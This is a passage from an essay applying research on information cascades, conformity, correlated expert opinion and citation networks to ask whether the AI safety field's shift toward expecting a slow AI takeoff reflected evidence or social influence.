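A cascade of a thousand researchers rests on the same 3-to-1 odds of slow takeoff as a cascade of three. All of them can work this out, since they know that later declarations carried no information. If somebody publishes one new finding that points to fast takeoff and is as reliable as a single researcher's private signal, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1. The next researcher whose private signal favours fast takeoff will give slow takeoff a 36% probability and say "fast". Private signals then influence declarations again, and a new cascade can form in either direction.

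A consensus that rests on pooled evidence is much harder to overturn. If 25 researchers have published their signals and 17 of them point to slow, the odds in favor of slow are (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,000 to 1. The same new finding would lower them to about 900 to 1, and nobody would change sides.

Cascades can break even without any new finding. In one example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the right answer has a 10% chance of being redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance of changing. This possibility is enough to make people rely on their own signals again, and the community reverses itself more than 9% of the time. Deep learning may have had a similar effect on AI safety, by making people wonder whether the older arguments about self-rewriting programs still applied.

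### Experiments with urns

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the model on people. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random and had six participants take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Participants were paid for correct guesses. In 56 rounds, the early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough that a rational person would follow them even after drawing a contrary ball. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds.

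Most people thus followed the crowd when they should have, though a fair number did not. According to a review of such experiments by Georg Weizsäcker (2010), people rely on their own signals more often than is good for their earnings. This stubbornness can still help everyone who chooses later, because it reveals signals that rational choices would have hidden. Traders from the Chicago Board of Trade also followed others into wrong choices against their own signals, so professionals do not seem immune to cascades.

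A more recent experiment suggests that imitation can help. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had 606 participants guess whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. Participants guessed 20 times in each game and saw a new ball after each guess. In some games, everyone in a group of eight saw every ball the group had drawn, so the other members' guesses added no information. Even so, participants who also saw those guesses were right about five percentage points more often. Participants made most of their mistakes when the numbers of red and green balls were close, and in those cases they looked to the others' guesses. Seeing them raised the share of best choices in those cases from 73% to 79%.

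Arguments about takeoff are much harder to evaluate than draws of coloured balls. A newcomer who gives some weight to what experienced readers concluded will probably judge these arguments better than one who ignores it. But seeing the guesses in the experiment also raised agreement by about ten points, roughly twice as much as it raised accuracy, so anyone who used the rise in agreement to measure the rise in accuracy would have overestimated it.

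Agranov and colleagues also ran games in which people saw the others' guesses but only their own balls. These participants did better than people working alone, yet groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Larger groups had an advantage only when members could also see one another's balls. This suggests that if a field's members mainly learn one another's conclusions, growing from 100 people to 300 may add very little to the reliability of their consensus.

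Imitation can also do harm. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) had people choose four at a time, with all four having seen the same earlier choices. Later participants should have allowed for this overlap, but hardly any did, and on average they would have done better to ignore everyone else.

### People who like to agree

In cascade models, people care only about being right, but in real life many also dislike standing apart. In a study by Solomon Asch, participants whose companions had made an obviously wrong judgement repeated it about 30% of the time rather than contradict it in public.

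Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, built this preference into a model of research. Each scientist in a network chooses between two treatments, A and B. A works half the time and B works slightly more often, but nobody knows this at the start. In every round the scientists try the treatment they prefer, see their own results and their neighbours', and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The value a scientist places on using A is

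estimated success rate of A + k × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B)

and the value of B follows the same pattern. The number k measures how much scientists care about agreeing.

A scientist whose nine neighbours all use A would lose 18 × k in agreement by switching to B. If k is 0.0005, the loss is 0.009, and evidence that B works 55% of the time instead of 50% can outweigh it. If k is 0.1, the loss is 1.8, and no evidence could make her switch alone, because no treatment can succeed more than 100% of the time and so the gain from switching can't exceed 1.

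In simulations of ten scientists on random networks, with B working 55% of the time, the group ended up using B in 96% of runs when k was 0.0005 and in only 55% when k was 0.1. The higher value gave results little better than choosing one treatment for the whole group by coin toss. When k was 1, all the scientists used the same treatment in 99% of runs, but they all believed in it in only about 16%. Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century British doctor, showed a similar gap between belief and practice. He had supervised a successful smallpox inoculation in Turkey and knew that the method worked, but was reluctant to perform it in front of his colleagues at home.

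The shape of the network also mattered. With k at 0.1, scientists arranged in a ring, each with two neighbours, settled on B in 87% of runs. When one scientist was instead connected to everyone else, the figure fell to 57%. The person at the centre has the most influence and is also under the most pressure to conform. AI safety has had such central figures, although Yudkowsky, at least, seems to have felt little pressure to conform.

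The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that conformity can help a group whose members can pool evidence only by stating their opinions. Weatherall and O'Connor accept this, but most of the benefit disappears in their model because scientists see one another's data. This suggests that conformity is mostly harmful in communities that publish their reasons.

They also point out that conformity and cascades produce very similar behaviour for different reasons. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the urn experiment in the laboratory and added a version that rewarded people for matching the others. They observed substantial cascades in both versions, so an observer could not tell from the announcements alone which motive was at work.

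It helps to ask people what they believe as well as what they choose, as Kariv (2004) did in the urn experiment reported in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*. A researcher in a cascade who says "slow" thinks slow takeoff is more likely and will say the same in an anonymous poll, while a conformist may answer differently there. To detect a cascade, one has to ask for independent impressions, meaning what people would believe from their own reasoning before adjusting for what others think. If signals are 70% accurate, about 30% of these impressions will contradict a correct cascade, and about 70% will contradict a wrong one.

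One modest finding can break a cascade, but conformists may all know about the finding and still keep their views. They change their views when enough of their neighbours have changed theirs, so a conformist consensus can last for years despite good evidence and then collapse because a few prominent people change their minds.

A mild wish to agree does less damage if people report exact probabilities. In Cheredina and Lukyanov's model, a person's stated opinion is a weighted average of their own belief and the consensus, so anyone who knows the weights can recover the belief. Rounding can hide it. Suppose the consensus is 60% and people give it four fifths of the weight. A 70% accurate signal moves a person's own belief to 78% if it is in favour and to 39% if it is against. The stated opinion would be 64% in the first case and 56% in the second, and both become 60% when rounded to the nearest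 ten.

### How many opinions a consensus is worth

Opinions can be correlated without any cascade or conformity, simply because people read the same things. Suppose n people each estimate some quantity, their errors have variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

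The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 50 people and r = 0.3, m is 50/15.7, or about 3.2. Adding 450 people raises it only to 3.3, because m can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.1, m for the original 50 would be about eight.

Finding people who make different mistakes would be better. If the 50 consist of two circles of 25, with errors correlated at 0.3 within each circle and uncorrelated between them, they count as about six independent people, nearly twice as many as before. This is why researchers outside Christiano's circle deserve extra weight.

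The correlation r in the formula is between people's errors, not their opinions. People who all see the truth clearly will agree perfectly, so agreement alone is not a problem. For takeoff the errors are unknown, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Related forecasts that have already come due, such as those about AI benchmarks, could give a rough estimate of r, provided that people make similar mistakes about both subjects. The formula applies strictly to averages of numerical estimates and is only a guide when people are choosing sides.

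### Signatures in a small field

In a cascade, the order in which private signals arrive matters. Signals that arrive as slow, slow, fast, fast lead everyone to say "slow", and the same four signals in the opposite order lead everyone to say "fast", though pooling them would give a tie either way. The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, with Peter Dodds, ran several separate online music markets in which listeners could see what others had downloaded, and the popularity rankings in different markets had little in common.

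Nobody can rerun the history of AI safety, but researchers can compare people who encountered Yudkowsky's case first with people who encountered Christiano's first. If the two groups still disagree after reading both, influence probably explains part of their views. MIRI's researchers, who were closest to Yudkowsky, mostly kept his view, but this is weak evidence of influence because MIRI would have attracted people who already agreed with him.

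The founders expected a fast takeoff, and a cascade that began with them should have continued in that direction. Imitation of the founders therefore can't explain the shift. It could explain why the older view lasted as long as it did, and a second cascade could explain how the newer view spread once something had broken the first. Christiano's post is an obvious candidate for what broke it. If the older consensus gave way mainly because of one blog post with little new data, it cannot have been based on much evidence.

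The collapse of a consensus after minor public news is a sign of a cascade only if people had been confident in it. Careful researchers who put slow takeoff at 55% may well drop below 50% after a minor finding, and rightly so, but researchers who claimed 95% and reversed themselves over the same finding had less evidence than they thought. The takeoff shift took about four years, which seems slow for the collapse of a cascade in such a small community. The same caution applies to the later partial recovery of intelligence-explosion views, since much depends on how strong the intervening evidence was.

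Confidence greater than a person's private reasons support is probably the most useful of these signatures. People who reason correctly in a cascade stay about 75% confident however many others join, but those who forget that followers are copying grow steadily more certain. Counting ten followers as independent signals would give them odds of nearly 5,000 to 1. If followers make this mistake, they should be surer than the people whose arguments they follow. Christiano gave slow takeoff only about a two-in-three chance, so a follower who claimed 95% would need some further reason that Christiano lacked or had underrated. This test requires probabilities from the followers and some record of whom they defer to.

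Several of the cascade model's assumptions fail in a forum community that publishes long arguments. Readers can see reasons as well as conclusions, many writers give probabilities, nobody has to speak in a fixed order, and people can return to a question after changing their minds. A strict cascade is therefore less likely there than among six people with an urn. But these differences protect the community less than they seem to, because more people hear the conclusions than the arguments. Someone who has heard at a party that the sensible people now expect a slow takeoff is in much the same position as Carol.

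The model's assumption that private signals are independent, with each person making a separate draw from the urn, fits AI safety worst. Most people in the field formed their first impression of takeoff from the same few books and posts, so their errors could be highly correlated even if nobody copied a conclusion. An outsider should therefore count separate analyses instead of supporters. Even separate analyses can overlap, so Christiano's post and Grace's companion piece, for example, are worth somewhat less than two independent opinions.

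## Philosophical tests of whether a consensus reflects knowledge

An outsider can't count separate analyses without knowing how the members of a field reached their views, and people rarely publish that. Philosophers have therefore looked for features of a consensus that are easier to check. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller asks when a community's agreement on a claim lets us infer that the claim is true. He assumes that we cannot independently check the claim, and between 2018 and 2022 nobody could independently check claims about takeoff.

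### Ruling out other explanations

Miller argues that a consensus is good evidence for a claim if the best explanation of the consensus is that its members share knowledge. He calls this a knowledge-based consensus. The inference is like that of someone who finds chewed cheese in a cupboard, hears squeaking, sees a small hole in the wall and concludes that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains all this. Before inferring that a consensus is knowledge-based, an outsider has to rule out three other explanations.

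A consensus can be right by luck. A person who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment has a true belief about the time but doesn't know the time. Similarly, if slow takeoff turns out to be correct, a researcher who accepted it only because their employer did will have been right by luck. A consensus can also result from what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, in which a shared bias or misleading evidence leads everyone to the same wrong answer and leaves them little chance of noticing. People may also agree for non-cognitive reasons, because agreement serves some purpose, and would then have agreed whether or not the claim was true.

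Drawing on Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), Miller illustrates non-cognitive agreement with a 1956 report, one of six that the National Academy of Sciences prepared on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The committee had to decide the largest acceptable dose. The geneticists who drafted the report disagreed seriously about which doses were safe, but they hid this in their joint statement. They worried that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if geneticists looked divided, and they believed that the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty. Anyone who took the statement at face value would have greatly overestimated how far the experts agreed.

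People in AI safety had some similar motives. They wanted machine-learning researchers and governments to take them seriously, and a gradual takeoff sounds less like science fiction than a sudden one. But no committee had to issue a joint view on takeoff, and MIRI published its dispute with Christiano at length, so organised concealment like that of 1956 is unlikely, though some researchers may have kept their doubts to themselves.

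### Miller's three conditions

Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the consensus meets three conditions. The social calibration condition requires members to mean the same thing by their terms and to share basic assumptions and standards of evidence. The consensus document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo arguably failed this condition, because governments could interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" as they liked. Members don't have to agree on everything. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics, so their consensus covers only what the mathematics predicts. Calibration is a matter of degree because people's interpretations can overlap a lot or a little.

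Apparent consilience of evidence means that several kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. If a pattern appears under several types of microscope, it is probably in the sample and not a product of one instrument. Miller asks only for apparent consilience because experts have no agreed method for combining different kinds of evidence, and reasonable methods can lead to different conclusions from the same studies. Apparent consilience is also a matter of degree, since a claim can have more or fewer lines of support, and these can overlap more or less.

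The social diversity condition requires people with different backgrounds and interests to accept the claim. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemical analyses of smoke. The evidence looks varied, but tobacco companies funded all of it, so their money explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Diversity also protects against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial. A field that leaves out one group may still have some of this protection.

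Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's view that sufficiently rigorous methods of assessing evidence can substitute for diversity. That may be true in medicine, but nobody has a rigorous method for weighing the chimpanzee analogy against the history of steamships, so diversity matters more for takeoff.

### Large and varied groups

Tucker (2004), in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*, proposes a test based only on facts about the people who agree. An outsider may infer that a consensus reflects knowledge if the group is large, varied and free from coercion. The reasoning is like that of a controlled experiment. If the members share no employer, ideology or interest that could explain their agreement, shared knowledge is the best remaining explanation.

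Tucker also considers who disagrees. *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Tucker points out that supporters of evolution include secular people and believers of many faiths, while creationists are all biblical fundamentalists and mostly American Protestants. Creationists dissent because they share a way of reading Genesis, but no single bias explains the agreement among such varied supporters of evolution.

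The group has to be large because small groups often have hidden ties. Tucker imagines four scientists who agree about the problem they work on. They might be a professor, her assistant, a former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. He thinks that hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough. If only a handful of specialists understand a subject, they may well know the answer, but an outsider can't tell this from their agreement and has to follow their reasoning. This makes it hard to use expert opinion on takeoff as a short cut, because very few people have studied the question closely.

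Miller objects that even a varied group can agree on a mistake, because different biases may happen to favour it. From the mid-1950s, doctors believed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival bacterial theory. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there, and drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. To try to overturn the consensus, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics.

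Such accidents rarely produce unanimity, but they can easily produce a large majority. Miller takes 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. Acceptance of slow takeoff was far from unanimous, so separate biases could have produced it. For example, engineers might have favoured it because their own work advances in small steps, and policy researchers because it leaves time for policy.

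### Whether people agreed on one claim

Slow takeoff does poorly on calibration because people used the term for several different claims. Christiano's claim was about world output. AI Impacts wrote about jumps in measures of technical performance, and Davidson estimated the time between two levels of automation. Someone who expects AI to improve without jumps, but to reach superintelligence within a year of its first large economic effects, would agree with AI Impacts and disagree with Christiano. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

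One could limit the consensus to what all its members accept, as Miller does with quantum mechanics. It would then be little more than the claim that weaker AI systems with noticeable effects will exist before the most powerful ones, which even Yudkowsky could largely accept. More people agree with a weaker version of the claim, but we learn less from their agreement about how much warning there will be. Christiano's test was precise enough to avoid this problem, but only for people who had that test in mind when they said they expected a slow takeoff.

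It isn't clear that AI safety had a consensus on slow takeoff in Miller's sense. He thinks a community has one when its institutions treat a view as settled and dissenters are marginal, as with the view that HIV causes AIDS. AI safety's institutions never treated slow takeoff as settled, and Yudkowsky, who rejected it, was among the best-known people in the field. The conditions for a consensus to reflect knowledge can still help an outsider decide how much weight to give a view that is widely but not universally accepted.

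### The evidence for slow takeoff

The four main arguments for slow takeoff came from the history of technology, the history of economic growth, the incentives of companies and the behaviour of machine-learning systems.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a technological jump by how many years early it arrived on the previous trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. Of the 38 trends in the study, 12 had at least one clear jump of a century or more. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, and the rate for technology in general is probably lower, given how AI Impacts chose its trends. The study also covered chess programs and image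 recognition. Chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had none that large in 2012 either, when a neural network called AlexNet greatly improved on earlier systems, but that comparison used only two years of earlier data.

This is good evidence that large jumps are rare, but AI could be one of the exceptions. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes got faster for years without being able to cross the Atlantic. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, because years of gradual improvement affected the record for crossing speed all at once. AI might likewise improve gradually until it can do AI research unaided, and then improve much faster. The results also depend on how one extrapolates a trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early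 if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a fixed date.

Growth in world output has sped up over thousands of years, and the economic argument treats AI as another acceleration. Since the economy has nearly always passed through intermediate growth rates before, it will probably do so again. This evidence bears on Christiano's test more directly than the records for ships and bridges do. But there have been only a few great accelerations, and humans did the inventing in all of them, so they may be a poor guide to an economy in which machines do it. Davidson's model describes how AI could gradually take over more kinds of work. Because it assumes automation rises smoothly with computing power and better algorithms, it can estimate how long a gradual takeoff would last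 but can't test whether takeoff will be gradual. It also came out in 2023, too late to explain the shift.

The argument that weaker versions come first depends on incentives. If many well-funded groups are trying to build something valuable, one of them will usually release a worse version before anyone builds the best one. The argument is less reliable in small fields such as aviation in 1903, where two brothers could make several advances before their rivals caught up. It became stronger for AI during the 2010s because the field attracted much more money and many more researchers. It gives good reason to expect weaker versions, but Yudkowsky's example of the Chicago reactor shows that they might have little effect and might come only shortly before the powerful one.

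The newest line of evidence came from machine learning. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developers train it with more computing power, by roughly a tenth for each tenfold increase. Abilities can still appear abruptly. GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while a version of the model one thirteenth of its size did so less than 10% of the time. The smooth trend also came from models that humans had designed and trained, so it may not hold once AI systems are improving AI.

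### How independent the evidence was

These lines of evidence came from few people. Three of the main texts on takeoff appeared within two days, all from Christiano, Grace, or AI Impacts, which the two had founded together in 2014. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) appeared on 23 February, and Christiano and Grace each published a post the next day. Grace wrote that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time.

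Some details make this less worrying. MIRI housed AI Impacts, but most of MIRI's researchers expected a fast takeoff, so AI Impacts was not simply adopting its host's opinion. It also collected arguments for a sudden jump and described the question as open, so it was not suppressing contrary evidence. The OpenAI researchers worked at the same company as Christiano, but they were mainly trying to learn how best to use computing power, so their findings are the most independent of the four lines.

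All four lines share an assumption, however. They give good reason to expect a slow takeoff only if AI near human level keeps behaving like earlier technology, with no threshold beyond which it suddenly improves much faster. Suppose that someone starts at even odds and that each line makes slow takeoff twice as likely relative to fast. If the lines were independent, the odds would rise to 16:1, or 94%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the four lines are worthless and the odds stay even. The probability of slow takeoff is then

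0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.81

Further evidence of the same kind could never raise the probability of slow takeoff above 85%. The numbers are invented, and a 50% chance of slow takeoff is generous if there really is a threshold. To get above 85%, supporters of slow takeoff would need evidence about the threshold itself, such as measurements of how much AI research speeds up as AI systems do more of it. Very little such evidence existed before 2022. Slow takeoff therefore meets the consilience condition moderately well, because several kinds of evidence support it but all of them depend on the same important assumption.

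### Who agreed

By 2022 the AI safety field had a few hundred members, which may meet Tucker's requirement for size but not for variety. Many of them worked around San Francisco or Oxford and depended on the same few funders. People with such similar lives could easily share a bias that none of them notices.

Support from outside the field would help. Hanson can't have copied Christiano, whose post came ten years after Hanson made his case, but Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose work Miller discusses, would still give their agreement some weight. He holds that a second person's agreement counts to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. This includes people who hear a view and then examine it critically,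 as Christiano clearly did. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker than two independent ones.

Hanson's claim also differed from Christiano's. He expected a transition lasting decades or longer, while Christiano thought a few years would probably separate very powerful AI from incredibly powerful AI. Many economists expect AI to spread gradually, but few expect world output to double in four years, as Christiano's slow takeoff requires. Counting Hanson and these economists as supporters makes the consensus more diverse, but its members then no longer agree on one claim. Most supporters of Christiano's claim are inside AI safety.

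### The same test applied to fast takeoff

The fast-takeoff view does no better on calibration. The upper end of Yudkowsky's 2008 range, a few years, overlaps with the slow takeoff in Davidson's model. Two people could therefore expect a transition of the same length, and one could call it fast while the other calls it slow.

It does worse on consilience. Its supporters relied mainly on two arguments: that AI would improve itself, and that the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans was short. These arguments are partly separate, because early humans did not redesign their own brains. But both require a threshold at which small improvements begin to have enormous effects, and Yudkowsky was the main advocate of both. Garfinkel also complained that Bostrom's book never directly weighed a jump against a smoother expansion. This counts against the view because apparent consilience requires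 people to consider the evidence on the other side. However, Yudkowsky did discuss such evidence at length in 2008 and 2021.

Fast takeoff does worst on diversity. Its most committed supporters worked at MIRI, so they shared an employer and a founder, much like Tucker's four scientists. I. J. Good reached a similar view in the 1960s, before the field existed, so his role is roughly the same as Hanson's for slow takeoff. In both cases, later writers inherited some of the earlier man's arguments.

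An outsider who used Tucker's rule about dissenters to attribute MIRI's view to its members' shared background would be judging too quickly, since many of them may have joined MIRI because they already agreed with it. MIRI's researchers had also thought about takeoff for longer than almost anyone else and may have understood it better, though their agreement with one another is very weak evidence that they did. The wider agreement on slow takeoff is somewhat stronger evidence for that view, but in 2022 an outsider could have learned much more by comparing AI Impacts' data with Yudkowsky's objections than by counting the people on each side.

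## What citation and publication records can reveal

Scientists record whose work they rely on by citing papers, and AI safety writers do much the same by linking to posts. An outsider can study these records without guessing at anyone's motives. Sociologists have used them to work out when scientific disputes ended, and other researchers have used them to check whether the resulting agreement was sound.

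### How sharply a literature divides

The sociologist Bruno Latour compared an accepted fact to a black box, which people use without looking inside. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman (2010) looked for signs of this acceptance in citations. They linked the papers on a question to the papers they cite, then used a computer to sort them all into communities that mostly cite their own members. As a consensus forms, the divisions between these communities should become less pronounced.

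Modularity measures how sharply the network divides into communities. In its simplest form, it is the share of citations that stay within a community, minus the share that would do so if authors cited at random. With two communities of equal size, random citing would keep half of all citations inside. If 90% stay inside, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and if 60% do, it is 0.1.

Researchers repeat the calculation for a window of years that moves forward through the literature, and they adjust for the number of papers in each window. They take a low value that lasts as a sign of consensus. In a later article, Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, described three patterns:

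- In a spiral, researchers settle a question quickly and go on to new questions that the answer raises, as in climate change research.
- In a cycle, they keep returning to the old question, as in research on smoking in the 1950s.
- In a flat pattern, they keep answering outside critics whose objections are irrelevant to the science, as in research on autism and vaccines.

In 2013, while the US Supreme Court was considering same-sex marriage, lawyers and judges disagreed about whether social scientists had reached a consensus on how the children of same-sex couples fare. To find out, adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, applied this method to 19,430 publications. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply over the next ten years and then stayed low. Since modularity can't show what a field has agreed on, they also read the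 most-cited papers from several periods. The early papers had mixed results, while the later ones mostly found no differences between these children and others.

A keyword search had brought in many irrelevant papers, so adams and Light repeated the analysis on smaller sets. They started from the works cited in legal briefs and a medical consensus statement, and followed citations outwards for one, two or three steps. Each set showed the same pattern, but the consensus seemed to arrive later in the sets closest to the starting point. The estimated date of a consensus therefore depends partly on which papers the analysis includes.

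Low modularity also can't show whether an agreement is sound, because a bandwagon could lower it just as well as evidence could. In the literature on journal impact factors, which rate journals by how often people cite them, modularity fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s, according to *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*. Researchers had converged on a way of measuring journals, which is a convention rather than a discovery.

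### Hostile citations

Shwed and Bearman treated every citation as a positive link. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that authors also cite papers to attack them. When they extended the method to allow for negative citations, a small proportion of these changed the communities significantly. They also argued that the communities were specialised subfields, and that researchers who don't cite each other don't necessarily disagree.

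Research on HIV supports the point about subfields. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* reports that modularity in two HIV/AIDS journals generally rose between 1988 and 2008, although the field was advancing rapidly. But it dropped abruptly in the late 1990s, after the journals began labelling articles by discipline. Changes in publishing practices can evidently affect modularity even if nobody changes their mind.

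Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of communities in the method. They also argued that judging which citations are hostile requires an expert, who may be biased, whereas they had aimed to measure consensus without relying on experts. According to a project report on the grants database Grantome, the method detected an unexpected amount of contestation in smoking research during the 1970s, and interviews traced it to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette.

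Their reply is reasonable for large literatures in which attacks are rare. It is much weaker for takeoff, where some of the most important texts are rebuttals. Yudkowsky's commentary on Christiano's 2018 post quotes it at length to disagree with it, and a program that counted those references as support would place the two men on the same side of the debate.

### How selective citation can create authority

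Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how one medical claim became accepted. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim, along with their 675 citations related to it, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

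Of the ten papers whose experimental data he compared, four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these data, though equal treatment would have given them 40%. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the popular ones, so authors seem to have been avoiding the results rather than the people. Nobody published a rebuttal of the neglected results.

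Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to another. Of these paths, 95% passed through four review articles by a single research group, compared with about 8% expected for four papers chosen at random. Some authors changed the meaning of what they cited. One study had found none of the relevant proteins in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Other papers cited hypotheses as if they were facts.

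To see how much the selective citing mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also cited the contrary results available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities, by a method similar to those search engines use to rank web pages.

He suggested that the real network might be an information cascade, since many authors may never have come across the critical papers. However, he studied one claim and did not test whether it was true. His results are good evidence that selective citation can give a claim authority it hasn't earned, but not that it often does.

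Selective citation doesn't require social pressure either. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls citing three twin studies of children's language problems in her talks. She later realised that for a year or two she had left out a fourth study with very different results, though she knew it well and had worked with its authors. A one-sided list of references may reflect ordinary forgetfulness.

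### Whether independent support is more reliable

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked published claims against an outside standard, a large set of experiments carried out by robots. Each of the 51,292 claims was that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

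Claims with more support in the literature were more reliable. Among effects that held up across experimental conditions, claims with the most support, about seven papers each, replicated 45.5% more often than chance. Claims with little support, most of them from a single paper, replicated 19% more often than chance.

Replication also depended on who provided the support. Danchev and colleagues examined 2,493 claims supported by several papers. The odds of replication were about six times as high when the papers had the least overlap in authors as when they had the most, and the same was true of methods. Papers that share authors tend to share methods too, so these two differences are not independent. In the most centralised communities, where a few people wrote a large share of the papers, the odds were about a third of those in the least centralised. A widely supported claim that only a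 centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from one paper.

Pairs of papers with an author in common nevertheless agreed more often (98.9% of the time) than pairs from separate teams (88.9%). The study is strong evidence that an outsider should discount agreement among close collaborators, though it can't prove that centralisation causes errors.

Applying its measure to takeoff shows how hard such overlap is to detect. Danchev and colleagues score independence as one minus the average overlap between pairs of papers. Two papers with exactly the same authors overlap by 1, and two with no author in common overlap by 0. Consider the three takeoff texts of February 2018, and assume that Grace wrote AI Impacts' page as well as her own post. One pair then overlaps completely and the other two pairs don't overlap at all, so the score is

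1 − (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67

This is too generous, because it misses the close ties between Christiano and Grace. A measure for AI safety would have to include shared employers, acknowledgements and comments on drafts.

Ideas that stay within a close circle are also more likely to fall out of favour suddenly. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) followed 28,504 biomedical subfields and measured the social distance between the scientists who produced each one and those who cited it. The odds of an abrupt collapse in citations were 74% higher for subfields whose social reach was one standard deviation below the average than for those one standard deviation above it. Subfields in which star scientists wrote a large share of the papers were also more likely to collapse.

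One of their examples is Piero Anversa's work on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells, which attracted a lot of attention, largely from nearby groups. Other researchers could not replicate it, and journals retracted more than 30 related papers. Early work on cancer immunotherapy gained attention more slowly but reached distant groups, and two of its pioneers won a Nobel Prize in 2018. A collapse in citations doesn't prove that an idea was wrong, because researchers also leave a subject once they have answered its main questions.

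### What to look for in the record

The spiral pattern suggests that one sign of an evidence-driven consensus is that people use the agreed claim to ask new questions. This sign is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers can move on to new questions without settling the old one, as they did in Greenberg's case. There, 17 papers used animals or cell cultures to model the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to the original data went to the four supportive papers.

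New work counts for more as evidence if its results could show that the claim it builds on is wrong. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research tests the assumption of a slow takeoff, but a paper that starts from that assumption and asks how governments should regulate the weaker systems does not.

Support from groups that share neither authors nor methods is probably the strongest sign that a consensus rests on evidence, since Danchev and colleagues could compare such support with experimental results. Distant groups can also follow a fashion, but fashion is less likely to lead them to the popular answer through their own methods.

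Whether a paper cites contrary work is easier to check, but a citation means little if everyone already knows the opposing view. Most people who wrote about takeoff had heard of Yudkowsky, so a link to him might be just a courtesy. A supporter of slow takeoff answering a particular objection, such as Yudkowsky's example of the Chicago reactor, is more informative.

Following citations back to their source can also show whether a claim rests on something readers can check, such as measurements, or only on a remark that most experts now expect a slow takeoff. For takeoff, original arguments should count alongside data, because Christiano's post was mainly an argument and readers could assess it without trusting him.

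### Co-authorship in AI safety

The largest of these network studies to cover AI safety examines the field's relationship with AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased algorithms. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them.

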